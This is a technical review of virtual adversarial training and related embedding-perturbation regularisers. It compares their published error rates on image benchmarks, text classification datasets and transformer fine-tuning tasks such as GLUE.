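For linear regression with a fixed noise level, VAT's penalty reduces to a constant times ‖θ‖², which is ordinary weight decay. The two penalties differ in a deep network. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next can leave every output unchanged, but it changes the weight decay penalty. VAT's penalty stays the same because it depends only on the outputs.

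Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, connects VAT to the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that produced it. VAT is a special case of penalising this ratio if the target ratio is zero, the worst perturbation always has length ε, and the KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions, is replaced by a true distance. The choice of measure may not matter much. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Terjék got 82.46% accuracy with VAT and 83.54% with a variant that used squared differences between class scores and perturbations of varying length.

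In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tracked smoothness during training on two artificial problems, each with 16 labelled points in 100 dimensions. An untrained network is very smooth because it gives nearly the same output for every input. Smoothness fell rapidly under ordinary training but slowly under VAT. Both networks reached zero training error, but the one trained with VAT had a much lower test error.

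Smoothness alone doesn't make a classifier good, since one that gives every input the same answer is perfectly smooth. Miyato and colleagues point out that weight decay, dropout and random noise can also produce high smoothness by flattening the output everywhere, which lowers accuracy. The useful models had outputs that were smooth around the data but still changed sharply between the classes.

### Results on images

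Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training, which is the same method except that it skips the power iteration and uses a random direction of length ε instead of the worst one. The table gives test error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Each row uses the same network throughout, and the semi-supervised rows have no ordinary baseline trained on the labels alone.

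| Data | Labels | Ordinary training | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | not reported | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |

The gain is largest with 100 labels on MNIST. The 2015 experiments used a different network but suggest how much the unlabelled images help, with error falling from 21.98% using the 100 labels alone to 2.33% using VAT. However, the choice of ε relied on a further 1,000 labelled images held out for validation.

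VAT also did better than adversarial training when every label was available. On MNIST, VAT had an error of 0.64%. Adversarial training had an error of 0.79% with a max-norm limit and 0.71% with a Euclidean one, both averaged over ten runs. About half of VAT's lead over the max-norm version therefore disappears when both methods use the Euclidean norm, leaving a difference of seven images out of 10,000. A ladder network, which learns to reconstruct clean signals from noisy ones at several layers, had a lower error than either method, at 0.57%.

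On the harder datasets, Miyato and colleagues got their best results by adding entropy minimisation, a term that rewards confident predictions. In a larger network, this lowered error from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN. When they also trained on shifted images for both datasets and mirrored images for CIFAR-10, the errors fell to 10.55% and 3.86%, the lowest published for semi-supervised learning at the time. Terjék got 82.46% accuracy, or 17.54% error, with what was meant to be the same network but a learning rate that did not decay, so the results seem to depend a good deal on training details.

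#### Why random directions do worse

For small ε, VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while random perturbation penalises the average eigenvalue. If only a few of several thousand directions have any curvature, the average is tiny. In the logistic example, a random direction would on average give half the worst-case penalty with two inputs, but only 1/784 of it with 784 inputs.

Choosing the worst direction does more than make the training gradient less noisy. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues found that the gradient of the random penalty varied up to three times as much, relative to its mean, as VAT's. They then averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step, which cuts the variation to a third, and tuned the penalty's weight to its best value, 7. Random perturbation still did worse than VAT with a weight of 1.

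### Perturbation size and the weight of the penalty

VAT has two main settings, ε and the weight α. For small ε, the penalty is proportional to αε², so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α, and there is little reason to tune both. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε. For larger ε, the second-order approximation becomes inaccurate and the two settings are no longer interchangeable.

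The best ε was sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the value with the lowest validation error produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the perturbation is too small to alter the content of the image. At larger values, error rose because the penalty was smoothing the output over images unlike any in the data.

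In *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Suzuki and Sato (2020) describe the trade-off in choosing ε. Two inputs of the same class that lie more than 2ε apart are not guaranteed to get the same answer, but with a larger ε the smoothed region may cross into another class, as in adversarial training. They partly avoided the problem by raising ε gradually from zero during training. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 13.68% with an ε of 6, 14.31% with a fixed ε of 10, and 13.26% with a gradual rise to 10.

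Their main proposal was to replace added noise with the worst-case choice of transformations that should preserve the class, such as small rotations and shifts. Combined with VAT's noise and a gradual increase in ε, this reduced error to 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and to 2.86% on SVHN, where VAT had 5.32%. Random transformations without the search also beat VAT on CIFAR-10 (12.71%), but not on SVHN (6.06%).

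Such transformations require knowing which changes to an input preserve its class. That is fairly easy for photographs. VAT needs only an input vector and a gradient, which is part of its appeal for word embeddings and acoustic features.

### Error on virtual adversarial examples

To test whether VAT also protects a network against adversarial perturbations, Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with it and one without. They computed virtual adversarial examples for each network and tested both networks on both sets. At an ε of around 1, where the images were distorted but still recognisable, the network trained with VAT made far fewer mistakes, including on examples computed for the other network. With much larger perturbations, the VAT network changed its answers more often than the ordinary one did. They regard this as the more natural behaviour, since the original object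 is no longer visible in those images.

Miyato and colleagues reported the results only as curves, and their attack was the same one-step approximation that VAT uses in training. They did not try a multi-step attack, the kind that exposed the weakness of one-step adversarial training. Their experiment is therefore evidence of local smoothness but provides little evidence about error under attack in general.

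### Can VAT entrench wrong guesses?

The virtual label may be wrong. If the model classifies an unlabelled image of a cat as a dog, VAT trains it to predict "dog" for nearby inputs too. In the logistic example, the penalty does little to correct such a mistake. When the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the adversarial loss computed with the true label is 5.6, but VAT's penalty is about 0.005, the same as for a confident correct answer. VAT also moves the boundary away from wrongly classified inputs, just as it does from correctly classified ones.

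Two features of the method limit the damage. The labelled loss can still change the prediction, and the virtual label changes with it. The virtual label also keeps the model's uncertainty, so a 55% guess stays at 55%, whereas the older method of pseudo-labelling turns sufficiently confident guesses into definite labels. Entropy minimisation weakens this protection by making uncertain guesses more confident, whether or not they are right.

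*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of semi-supervised methods, provides the nearest thing to a test of the worry about wrong guesses. When a network was trained from scratch on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with only four labels per class, VAT and several other older methods barely converged. Wang and colleagues suggest that so few labels may not be enough for the unlabelled images to form correct clusters. With a pretrained network, whose representation already separates the classes to some extent, VAT reached an error of 21.29%, compared with 26.08% for training on the labels alone. These results fit the worry, but Wang and colleagues did not track whether early mistakes persisted.

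### Comparisons on equal terms

Published results for semi-supervised methods came from different networks, training schedules and amounts of tuning, so they were hard to compare. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested the main methods and a baseline without unlabelled data on one network, with 1,000 tuning trials each. The main alternatives to VAT were the Π-model, which penalises differences between two noisy passes over the same input, and Mean Teacher, which takes its targets from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average. The table shows test errors with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN.

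| Method | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, same network | SVHN, published | SVHN, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 20.26% | – | 12.83% |
| Π-model | 12.36% | 16.37% | 4.82% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 12.31% | 15.87% | 3.95% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 11.36% | 13.86% | 5.42% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 10.55% | 13.13% | 3.86% | 5.35% |

VAT's rank rose when the methods were compared on a shared network. On SVHN, plain VAT had the worst published figure of the four methods but drew level with Mean Teacher on the shared network. On CIFAR-10, its lead over Mean Teacher doubled to two percentage points. VAT with entropy minimisation came first on both datasets, both in the published figures and on the shared network.

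The more damaging results concern semi-supervised learning as a whole. Semi-supervised methods gained less over well-tuned baselines. The original Π-model paper reported a fall in error from 34.85% to 12.36% on CIFAR-10, where Oliver and colleagues found a fall from 20.26% to 16.37%. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% without unlabelled data. Pretraining the shared network on labelled ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuning it on the 4,000 labels gave 12.09%, better than any semi-supervised method they tried. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised the error only to 12.91%.

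They also tested unlabelled images from the wrong classes. The classifier had to distinguish six kinds of animal, and some or all of the unlabelled images showed other things. With enough of a mismatch, adding unlabelled data could give worse results than leaving it out. Tuning is also difficult because results on a realistically small validation set were too noisy to tell the methods apart. VAT's most important setting, ε, had to be 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on SVHN, so it does not carry over between datasets.

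By 2022, newer methods had overtaken VAT. In tests that started from pretrained networks, Wang and colleagues ranked VAT joint 12th of 14 methods on images, eighth of 12 on text and ninth of 12 on audio. Every method above it on text and audio trains the model to give the same answer on a mildly altered and a heavily altered version of an input. To address the problem of wrong guesses, these methods also ignore unlabelled inputs on which the model is not confident enough.

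VAT still beat training on the labels alone in 20 of the 28 settings, but its results varied widely. In spoken keyword recognition with 50 labels, its error of 2.18% was the lowest of all the semi-supervised methods and close to the 2.12% from training on the full labelled set. In musical genre recognition with 100 labels, its error was 79.51%, compared with 52.16% for a model trained without the unlabelled recordings.

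## Sentiment and topic classifiers with perturbed word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training (AT) and virtual adversarial training (VAT) to text, to their knowledge for the first time. Their classifiers labelled reviews as positive or negative and sorted articles by topic. Miyato et al. perturbed word embeddings rather than words, and aimed only to lower error on clean inputs.

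### Perturbing a whole sequence

One-hot vectors do not allow small changes, because every word is equally far from every other, so Miyato and colleagues perturb the embeddings instead. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text, in order, into one vector s. The film reviews in their data average 239 words and each embedding has 256 numbers, so s has 61,184 entries for a review of average length.

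For adversarial training, write J(s) for the loss on the true label. The perturbation is the gradient of this loss, rescaled to length ε:

r_adv = ε ∇J(s) / ‖∇J(s)‖₂

This is the one-step attack under a Euclidean limit. The limit applies to the whole text, so the words that affect the loss most move furthest. Suppose the gradient has length 0.03 at "not", 0.04 at "good" and zero at every other word. Its total length is 0.05, so an ε of 5 moves "not" by 3, "good" by 4 and the other words not at all.

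When all the words in a text share one perturbation limit, the same ε also allows less perturbation per word in a longer text. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, tuned ε separately for seven datasets, and the values they chose mostly rose with text length. They used 5 for film reviews averaging 268 words, 2 for product reviews averaging 125 and 1 for news items averaging 46.

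Adversarial training minimises J(s) + J(s + r_adv), averaged over the labelled texts, so clean and perturbed texts have equal weight, as on MNIST. VAT keeps J(s) for the labelled texts and adds the KL divergence between the outputs for s and s + r_vadv, averaged over both labelled and unlabelled texts. This is the same penalty as for images, and a single power iteration again finds r_vadv.

### Keeping the embeddings to a fixed scale

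Pixels have a fixed range, but embeddings are parameters that training can change. Training could multiply every embedding by ten and divide the weights applied to them by ten without changing the model's predictions. A perturbation of length ε would then have a tenth of its former effect, so both penalties would fall without the classifier becoming smoother. Goodfellow and colleagues had met the same problem when they perturbed hidden layers with unbounded outputs.

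Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embedding v of each word k:

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each coordinate over the vocabulary, with every word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by ten, so v̄_k doesn't change.

Normalisation also makes it easier to interpret ε. Each coordinate has a variance of 1, so an embedding of 256 numbers has a typical length of √256, or 16, and the combined embedding vector for a 239-word review has a length of about 247. An ε of 5, which worked well for both methods on film reviews, is about 2% of the combined vector's length.

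Normalisation alone did not lower error. On film reviews, the baseline had an error of 7.39% with it and 7.33% without it. Sachan and colleagues later left it out because it lowered accuracy in their first experiments, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) left it out of *FreeLB*, which perturbs the embeddings of transformers. Both groups still reduced clean error. Perhaps their embeddings started from pretrained values and did not have time to grow much, but Sachan and colleagues do not report the lengths of the embeddings after training.

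### Pretraining, data and tuning

The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates a vector of 1,024 numbers after reading each word of a text. A small hidden layer then turns the final vector into class probabilities. Before training the classifier, Miyato and colleagues train the embeddings and the LSTM as a language model to predict each next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts.

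The 2016 work took language-model pretraining from *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015). On film reviews, that paper's LSTM had an error of 13.50% without pretraining, 7.64% with language-model pretraining, and 7.24% when pretrained to reproduce its own input. (The paper's text gives 8.98% for the language model, but its table gives 7.64%, which later work cites.) Every 2016 result includes language-model pretraining, so AT and VAT had to improve on a network that had already learned a good deal from the unlabelled text.

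The experiments used five datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Labelled for training | Test | Unlabelled | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 239 |
| Elec | Amazon reviews of electronics | 2 | 24,792 | 24,897 | 197,025 | 110 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Snippets of film reviews | 2 | 9,596 | 1,066 | 7,911,684 | 20 |
| DBpedia | Wikipedia pages | 14 | 560,000 | 70,000 | none | 49 |
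| RCV1 | Reuters news articles | 55 | 15,564 | 49,838 | 668,640 | 153 |

Rotten Tomatoes has no unlabelled texts of its own, so Miyato and colleagues used Amazon film reviews instead.

The baseline had pretraining and dropout on the embeddings but no perturbation. Miyato and colleagues chose the architecture, batch size and number of training steps by the baseline's results on validation texts and used them for every method, which favoured the baseline. They then tuned the dropout rate for each method, but AT and VAT had one more hyperparameter to tune, ε.

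### Film reviews: how much the direction matters

Miyato and colleagues also trained two controls with random noise in place of the adversarial perturbation. The control for AT added noise only to labelled reviews, while the control for VAT penalised changes in the output on both labelled and unlabelled reviews. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later repeated most of these experiments with their own code in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018). The table gives test error on IMDB.

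| Training | Texts perturbed | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 7.39% | 7.05% |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| AT | labelled | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| VAT | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% | 5.69% |
| AT and VAT together | labelled and unlabelled | 6.09% | not reported |

In 2016, VAT lowered the error by 1.48 percentage points, or about 370 reviews out of 25,000. Random noise with the same unlabelled reviews lowered it by 0.61 points, so about two-fifths of VAT's gain did not depend on finding a harmful direction, and the other 0.87 points came from choosing the direction. The gain in Sato and colleagues' repeat divides in nearly the same way, into 0.61 and 0.75 points. The direction mattered more for AT, which uses no unlabelled reviews. Noise accounted for only 0.19 points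 of AT's 1.18-point gain in 2016, and 0.31 of its 0.93-point gain in the repeat.

Random noise did better here than expected, given that a random direction in 61,184 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. The size of the noise may partly explain this, but neither paper states it clearly. Miyato and colleagues describe noise "with scaled norm, on each embedding in the sequence". If every word received noise of length ε, the total would be about 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. Sato and colleagues describe a random unit vector, which would be shorter than their ε of 5 unless they rescaled it. The comparison with random noise therefore only roughly separates the effect of smoothing from the effect of the adversarial direction.

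The smaller gaps in the table deserve less weight. AT and VAT differed by 75 reviews in 2016, and adding AT to VAT made the result worse by 45 reviews. However, the five methods that both groups tested ranked in the same order both times.

During training, the baseline and AT began to overfit and their loss on the test reviews rose again, while VAT's stayed low. AT eventually overfitted in its resistance to perturbations too, because it was trained to resist them only on the 25,000 labelled reviews.

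### The other datasets and a failure on short snippets

AT and VAT also lowered error on Elec, RCV1 and DBpedia, but VAT alone raised it on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Dataset | Baseline | AT | VAT | AT and VAT together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

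VAT reduced the error on RCV1 only slightly. Adding a second LSTM that read the articles backwards helped about as much, lowering the error with VAT from 7.05% to 6.71%.

DBpedia has no unlabelled texts, so something else must explain VAT's slight lead over AT there. That lead may not hold on other datasets. When Sachan and colleagues restricted both methods to the labelled IMDB reviews, the error rates were nearly identical, at 5.98% for VAT and 5.96% for AT.

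On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT's error was 1.2 points higher than the baseline's. Miyato and colleagues speculate that this was because the dataset has very few labelled sentences and those are very short. They suggest that the VAT penalty on unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the labelled sentences, so training favoured stable answers over correct ones. This can happen because a classifier that gives every text the same answer has a VAT penalty of zero. Adding the AT loss, which depends on the true labels, reduced the error to 16.6%, the lowest of the four methods.

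The training details fit this explanation. Each step used 64 labelled snippets for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the VAT penalty. Training ran for 10,000 steps without early stopping and used each labelled snippet about 70 times. Once a network has fitted its labelled snippets, they contribute almost no gradient, but the unlabelled texts still produce a penalty, which can then dominate the updates.

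A mismatch between Amazon reviews and Rotten Tomatoes snippets might also have contributed, since Oliver and colleagues found that unlabelled images could make a classifier worse if they did not match the labelled ones. But Dai and Le lowered their error on Rotten Tomatoes from 20.3% to 16.7% by pretraining on reviews from the same source, so the reviews were certainly of some use.

Later results conflict on whether too much unlabelled text is the problem. When Sachan and colleagues gradually added unlabelled IMDB reviews, VAT's results improved until there were 25,000, the same as the number of labelled reviews, and then got sharply worse. But when Sato and colleagues used the full pool of 7.9 million Amazon reviews with Rotten Tomatoes, VAT lowered error from 17.36% to 14.26%. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they used validation results to decide when to stop training, which may have kept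 the penalty from dominating training, though neither Sachan's group nor Sato's isolated the cause.

The test set is also small, so a difference of 1.2 points is about 13 of its 1,066 snippets. Miyato and colleagues repeated the experiment on five random divisions of the data but do not say how much the results varied.

### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Language-model pretraining gives similar embeddings to words that fit the same sentences. "Good" and "bad" describe the same nouns, so they end up close together, which is unhelpful for judging reviews. Miyato and colleagues looked at the words nearest to each after training on IMDB, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

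In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", at a distance of 0.361. Random noise on labelled reviews hardly changed this, leaving "bad" sixth at 0.377. With AT it fell to 19th, at 0.463, and with VAT to 21st, at 0.464. Among the nearest words to "bad", "good" fell from fourth in the baseline to 36th with either method.

Their explanation is that adversarial training stops a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence. If "good" and "bad" were close together, a small step between them could turn a positive review into a negative one, so training moves them apart. Words of different strength also moved apart. After VAT, "good" dropped from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great".

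Miyato and colleagues conclude from a few example words that the quality of the embeddings improved, but Sachan and colleagues give reasons for a narrower conclusion. In their embeddings, "bad" was ninth-nearest to "good" before training on the reviews, and ordinary training alone removed it from the top ten. After they trained with AT, VAT and entropy minimisation together, the words nearest to "good" were "funny", "well-acted" and "interesting". These don't mean the same as "good", but they tend to appear in positive reviews. The embeddings had become better suited to predicting the label, which may make them worse for other uses.

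### No claim of defence

Miyato and colleagues explicitly propose their method only as a regulariser, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They therefore do not report the model's error under attack.

The perturbation is also small compared with the distance between words such as "good" and "bad". If both words have embeddings of the typical length of 16, their cosine distance in the baseline puts them about 14 apart. An ε of 5 would cover little more than a third of that distance, even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word. Training the classifier to withstand such changes therefore does not show how it will respond when a whole word is replaced.

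### Perturbations directed at real words

The perturbations are also hard to interpret, because a vector that leads to no particular word tells a researcher little about what the classifier is sensitive to. Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could read as word replacements. For a word with embedding w, they compute the direction to each other word k in the vocabulary:

d_k = (w_k − w) / ‖w_k − w‖₂

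The perturbation of that word is then a weighted sum of these directions:

r = Σ α_k d_k

The weights are set from the gradient of the loss, so α_k is large when a step towards word k would raise the loss steeply. ε limits the norm of the vector of all the weights in the text. VAT uses the divergence between the outputs instead of the loss.

Computing the directions between all pairs of words would take too long, so Sato and colleagues use only the ten words nearest to each word, and search for them again at every step. Much of the restriction on the perturbations also comes from this shortcut. A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has dimensions, so directions towards all of them could normally combine into any perturbation. With only ten directions, each word can move in at most ten of the 256 dimensions.

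The perturbed embedding still doesn't correspond to a word, since it usually mixes several directions, and some of the weights can be negative. To interpret it, Sato and colleagues pick the word with the largest weight. In one positive review, the perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". The best match for an unrestricted perturbation of the same review replaced the end-of-text marker with "Analyze".

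They expected the restriction to raise clean error, but it mostly did the opposite:

| Dataset | Baseline | AT | AT towards words | VAT | VAT towards words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |
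| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.93% |

The improvements on IMDB amount to ten reviews or fewer, but on Elec they are about 90 reviews for AT and 120 for VAT. On DBpedia the restriction slightly hurt performance, and AT towards words did worse than no perturbation. The high errors on RCV1 reflect weaker pretraining, which Sato and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. They suggest that the positions of real words contain information useful to a regulariser.

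Simpler ways of using those positions worked less well. On IMDB, AT had an error of 6.08% with the weighted sum, 6.64% when each perturbation used only the best direction, and 6.69% when it used random choices among the ten nearest words. The method therefore still needs the gradient. It also needs its own ε. Sato and colleagues set ε to 15 for the restricted methods and 5 for the others, but these values are not comparable because the first limits the weights and the second limits the length of the perturbation.

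Sato and colleagues also used the restricted perturbations to create actual attacks, by making the word replacement indicated by the largest perturbation in a text. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned a correct negative prediction into a positive one. This is a true adversarial example because the review's meaning stays the same. Replacing "better" with "worse" would not be one, because it may reverse the correct label. Sato and colleagues show a few such examples but do not measure how often the replacements succeed, so the readable perturbations can be used to inspect a classifier but not to estimate its error under attack.

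### Comparison with later pretrained models

VAT had the lowest published error on IMDB until 2018, according to *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019). Pretrained models that did not use adversarial training then overtook it. The first was ULMFiT, an LSTM pretrained as a language model on a large general corpus. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) reports an error of 4.6% for ULMFiT, compared with 5.91% for VAT. Transformers pretrained on still more text had lower errors. *XLNet* (2019) lists 4.51% for a large version of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and 3.20% for XLNet itself. On DBpedia, BERT and XLNet had errors of 0.64% and 0.60%, compared with 0.76% for VAT in 2016.

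LSTMs remained competitive for a while. Sachan and colleagues replaced language-model pretraining with pretrained word embeddings and trained their LSTM more carefully. With the ordinary loss alone, its error on IMDB was 6.43%. Adding VAT with unlabelled reviews lowered this to 5.52%. Adding entropy minimisation, which had also helped VAT on images, lowered it to 4.47%, and adding AT lowered it to 4.32%, slightly below both ULMFiT and BERT.

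That result has two drawbacks. The unlabelled reviews included the test reviews without their labels, so training smoothed the classifier's outputs on the same texts later used to measure its error. Training also took about 15 hours, compared with 15 minutes with the ordinary loss.

Comparisons with BERT depend on the version and the set-up. In *Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021), a fine-tuned BERT had an error rate of 6.2% on IMDB, slightly worse than the LSTM with VAT from 2016. On the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, its error rate was 13.2%, lower than the best results of Miyato and colleagues (16.6%) and Sato and colleagues (14.12%).

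Large language models can now classify reviews from a written instruction, without training on the task. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested twelve such models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 10,000 IMDB test reviews. Their accuracies ranged from 91% to 96%, and the most accurate model misclassified about 3.5% of the reviews. The 2016 LSTM with VAT, at 94.1%, is within that range. However, it was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews, while the large models may have already seen the IMDB data. *Poodle* (2025) raises the same possibility about its own test of a language model.

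Much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Turkmen and colleagues point to sarcastic and satirical reviews whose true sentiment is unclear and which all the models tend to misclassify. Cook and Song (2026) note in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that, for text classification in general, smaller fine-tuned models still often do better than large models without task-specific training, though the gap is narrowing.

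## Fine-tuned transformers: multi-step perturbation and its rivals

BERT, XLNet and many other models that outperformed the 2016 classifiers are transformers, networks that build each word's representation from the other words in the text. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer to a pretrained transformer and trains the whole network on labelled data for one task. The network has hundreds of millions of weights, but the task may have only a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning therefore overfits easily, and its results can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed.

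From 2019, several groups perturbed the embeddings during fine-tuning to reduce this overfitting. They mostly measured clean accuracy on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one text follows from another; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The GLUE organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually compare methods on the development sets. RTE's has only 277 pairs of texts, and SST-2's only 872 sentences.

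### FreeLB: a weight gradient from every step

Multi-step adversarial training normally discards most of its work. Each step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass, but only the final perturbation contributes to the weight update. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses every pass. For each batch of texts, it works like this:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ₀ of the embeddings, with a length of about 0.58ε.
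2. Run a forward and a backward pass on the perturbed embeddings. The backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α along its own gradient, and shrink it to length ε if it has become longer than that.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the total.

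The loss that training minimises is therefore an average over the path of the attack:

(1/K) [J(x + δ₀) + J(x + δ₁) + … + J(x + δ_{K−1})]

This acts like a batch K times as large, hence the name "free large-batch" training. The loss has no term for the clean text. It also omits the last perturbation, because step 4 updates δ once more after the final weight gradient. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on the four largest tasks, so half of the training signal there came from random noise and half from a one-step attack.

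On SST-2, ε was 0.6 and α was 0.1, so the random part of the perturbation was more than three times as long as the adversarial part. For a 25-token sentence, the adversarial part still changes the loss more than 40 times as much. Such a sentence has 25,600 embedding values in RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, so only about 1/160 of a random vector's length lies along the gradient.

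FreeLB needs K forward and K backward passes per update, so it takes two or three times as much compute as plain fine-tuning at the settings Zhu and colleagues chose.

The FreeLB paper reports the median of five fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa-large on each task. Compared with the paper's own runs of plain fine-tuning, FreeLB raised the score from 85.6% to 88.1% on RTE, from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA (a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100), and from 96.56% to 96.79% on SST-2. The gain is seven pairs on RTE and two sentences on SST-2. None of these differences would be convincing alone, but FreeLB beat the published RoBERTa scores on all eight tasks tested. It also beat the published scores of another transformer, ALBERT, on all eight, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. On the secret test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble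 of seven models for each task.

Part of FreeLB's gain depends on how it handles dropout. Dropout normally switches off different units in every pass, so each step of the attack would target a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same units off for all K passes. Without this, the RTE score fell from 88.1% to 87.1% and the CoLA score from 71.1 to 69.3.

They also measured local smoothness directly, with a 2,000-step search for the perturbation that raised the loss most. On all three tasks tested, the loss rose less after FreeLB than after plain fine-tuning. But on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the smoother model was slightly less accurate (91.17% against 91.67%).

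### SMART and ALUM: smoother outputs

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, went back to VAT and combined it with a limit on each weight update. Write S(p, q) for the KL divergence from p to q plus the divergence from q to p. Their loss has three terms:

J(x) + λ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of S(p(·|x), p(·|x + r)) + μ S(p(·|x), q(·|x))

The term weighted by λ is the VAT penalty, with a symmetric divergence and a max-norm limit. In the term weighted by μ, q is the output of a running-average copy of the network, as in Mean Teacher. This term penalises updates that change the model's outputs abruptly, which should help preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

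Jiang and colleagues took one attack step and limited the perturbation of each embedding value to ε = 10⁻⁵. For a 25-token sentence in RoBERTa-large, the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.0016, roughly 100 to 400 times smaller than FreeLB's limit.

SMART's attack adds two forward passes and one backward pass to ordinary training, and the running average adds another forward pass. If a backward pass uses twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common estimate, SMART uses about 2.7 times as much compute as plain fine-tuning.

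Jiang and colleagues trained BERT-base with each of the two extra terms removed in turn. On RTE, accuracy was 63.5% with plain fine-tuning, 71.2% with both terms, 70.8% without the VAT penalty and 71.2% without the limit on updates. Either term alone therefore gave all or nearly all of the gain, and the 0.4-point difference amounts to a single pair of texts. On MNLI, which has a much larger development set, the VAT penalty contributed more than the limit. Accuracy was 84.5% with plain fine-tuning, 85.6% with both terms, 84.8% without the VAT penalty and 85.4% without the limit.

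Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied VAT to pretraining as well. Their method, ALUM, keeps the loss simple:

J(x) + α max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(p(·|x + r), p(·|x))

Here ℓ is the training loss with the model's output on the clean input in place of the true label. Liu and colleagues preferred this target because, in pretraining, the missing word is often only one of several that would fit. They set α to 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning, and kept ε at 10⁻⁵. They found SMART's limit on updates largely unnecessary because they began with ordinary training and added the penalty later.

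The main test of ALUM used a BERT-base model pretrained on Wikipedia for a million steps, with the adversarial penalty applied in the second half. The test compared this model with an ordinary BERT trained for the same number of steps and another trained for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as ALUM. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy on MNLI was 84.5% for the ordinary model, 85.0% for the longer-trained one and 85.8% for ALUM. Extra training time alone therefore accounts for 0.5 points of ALUM's 1.3-point gain over the ordinary model.

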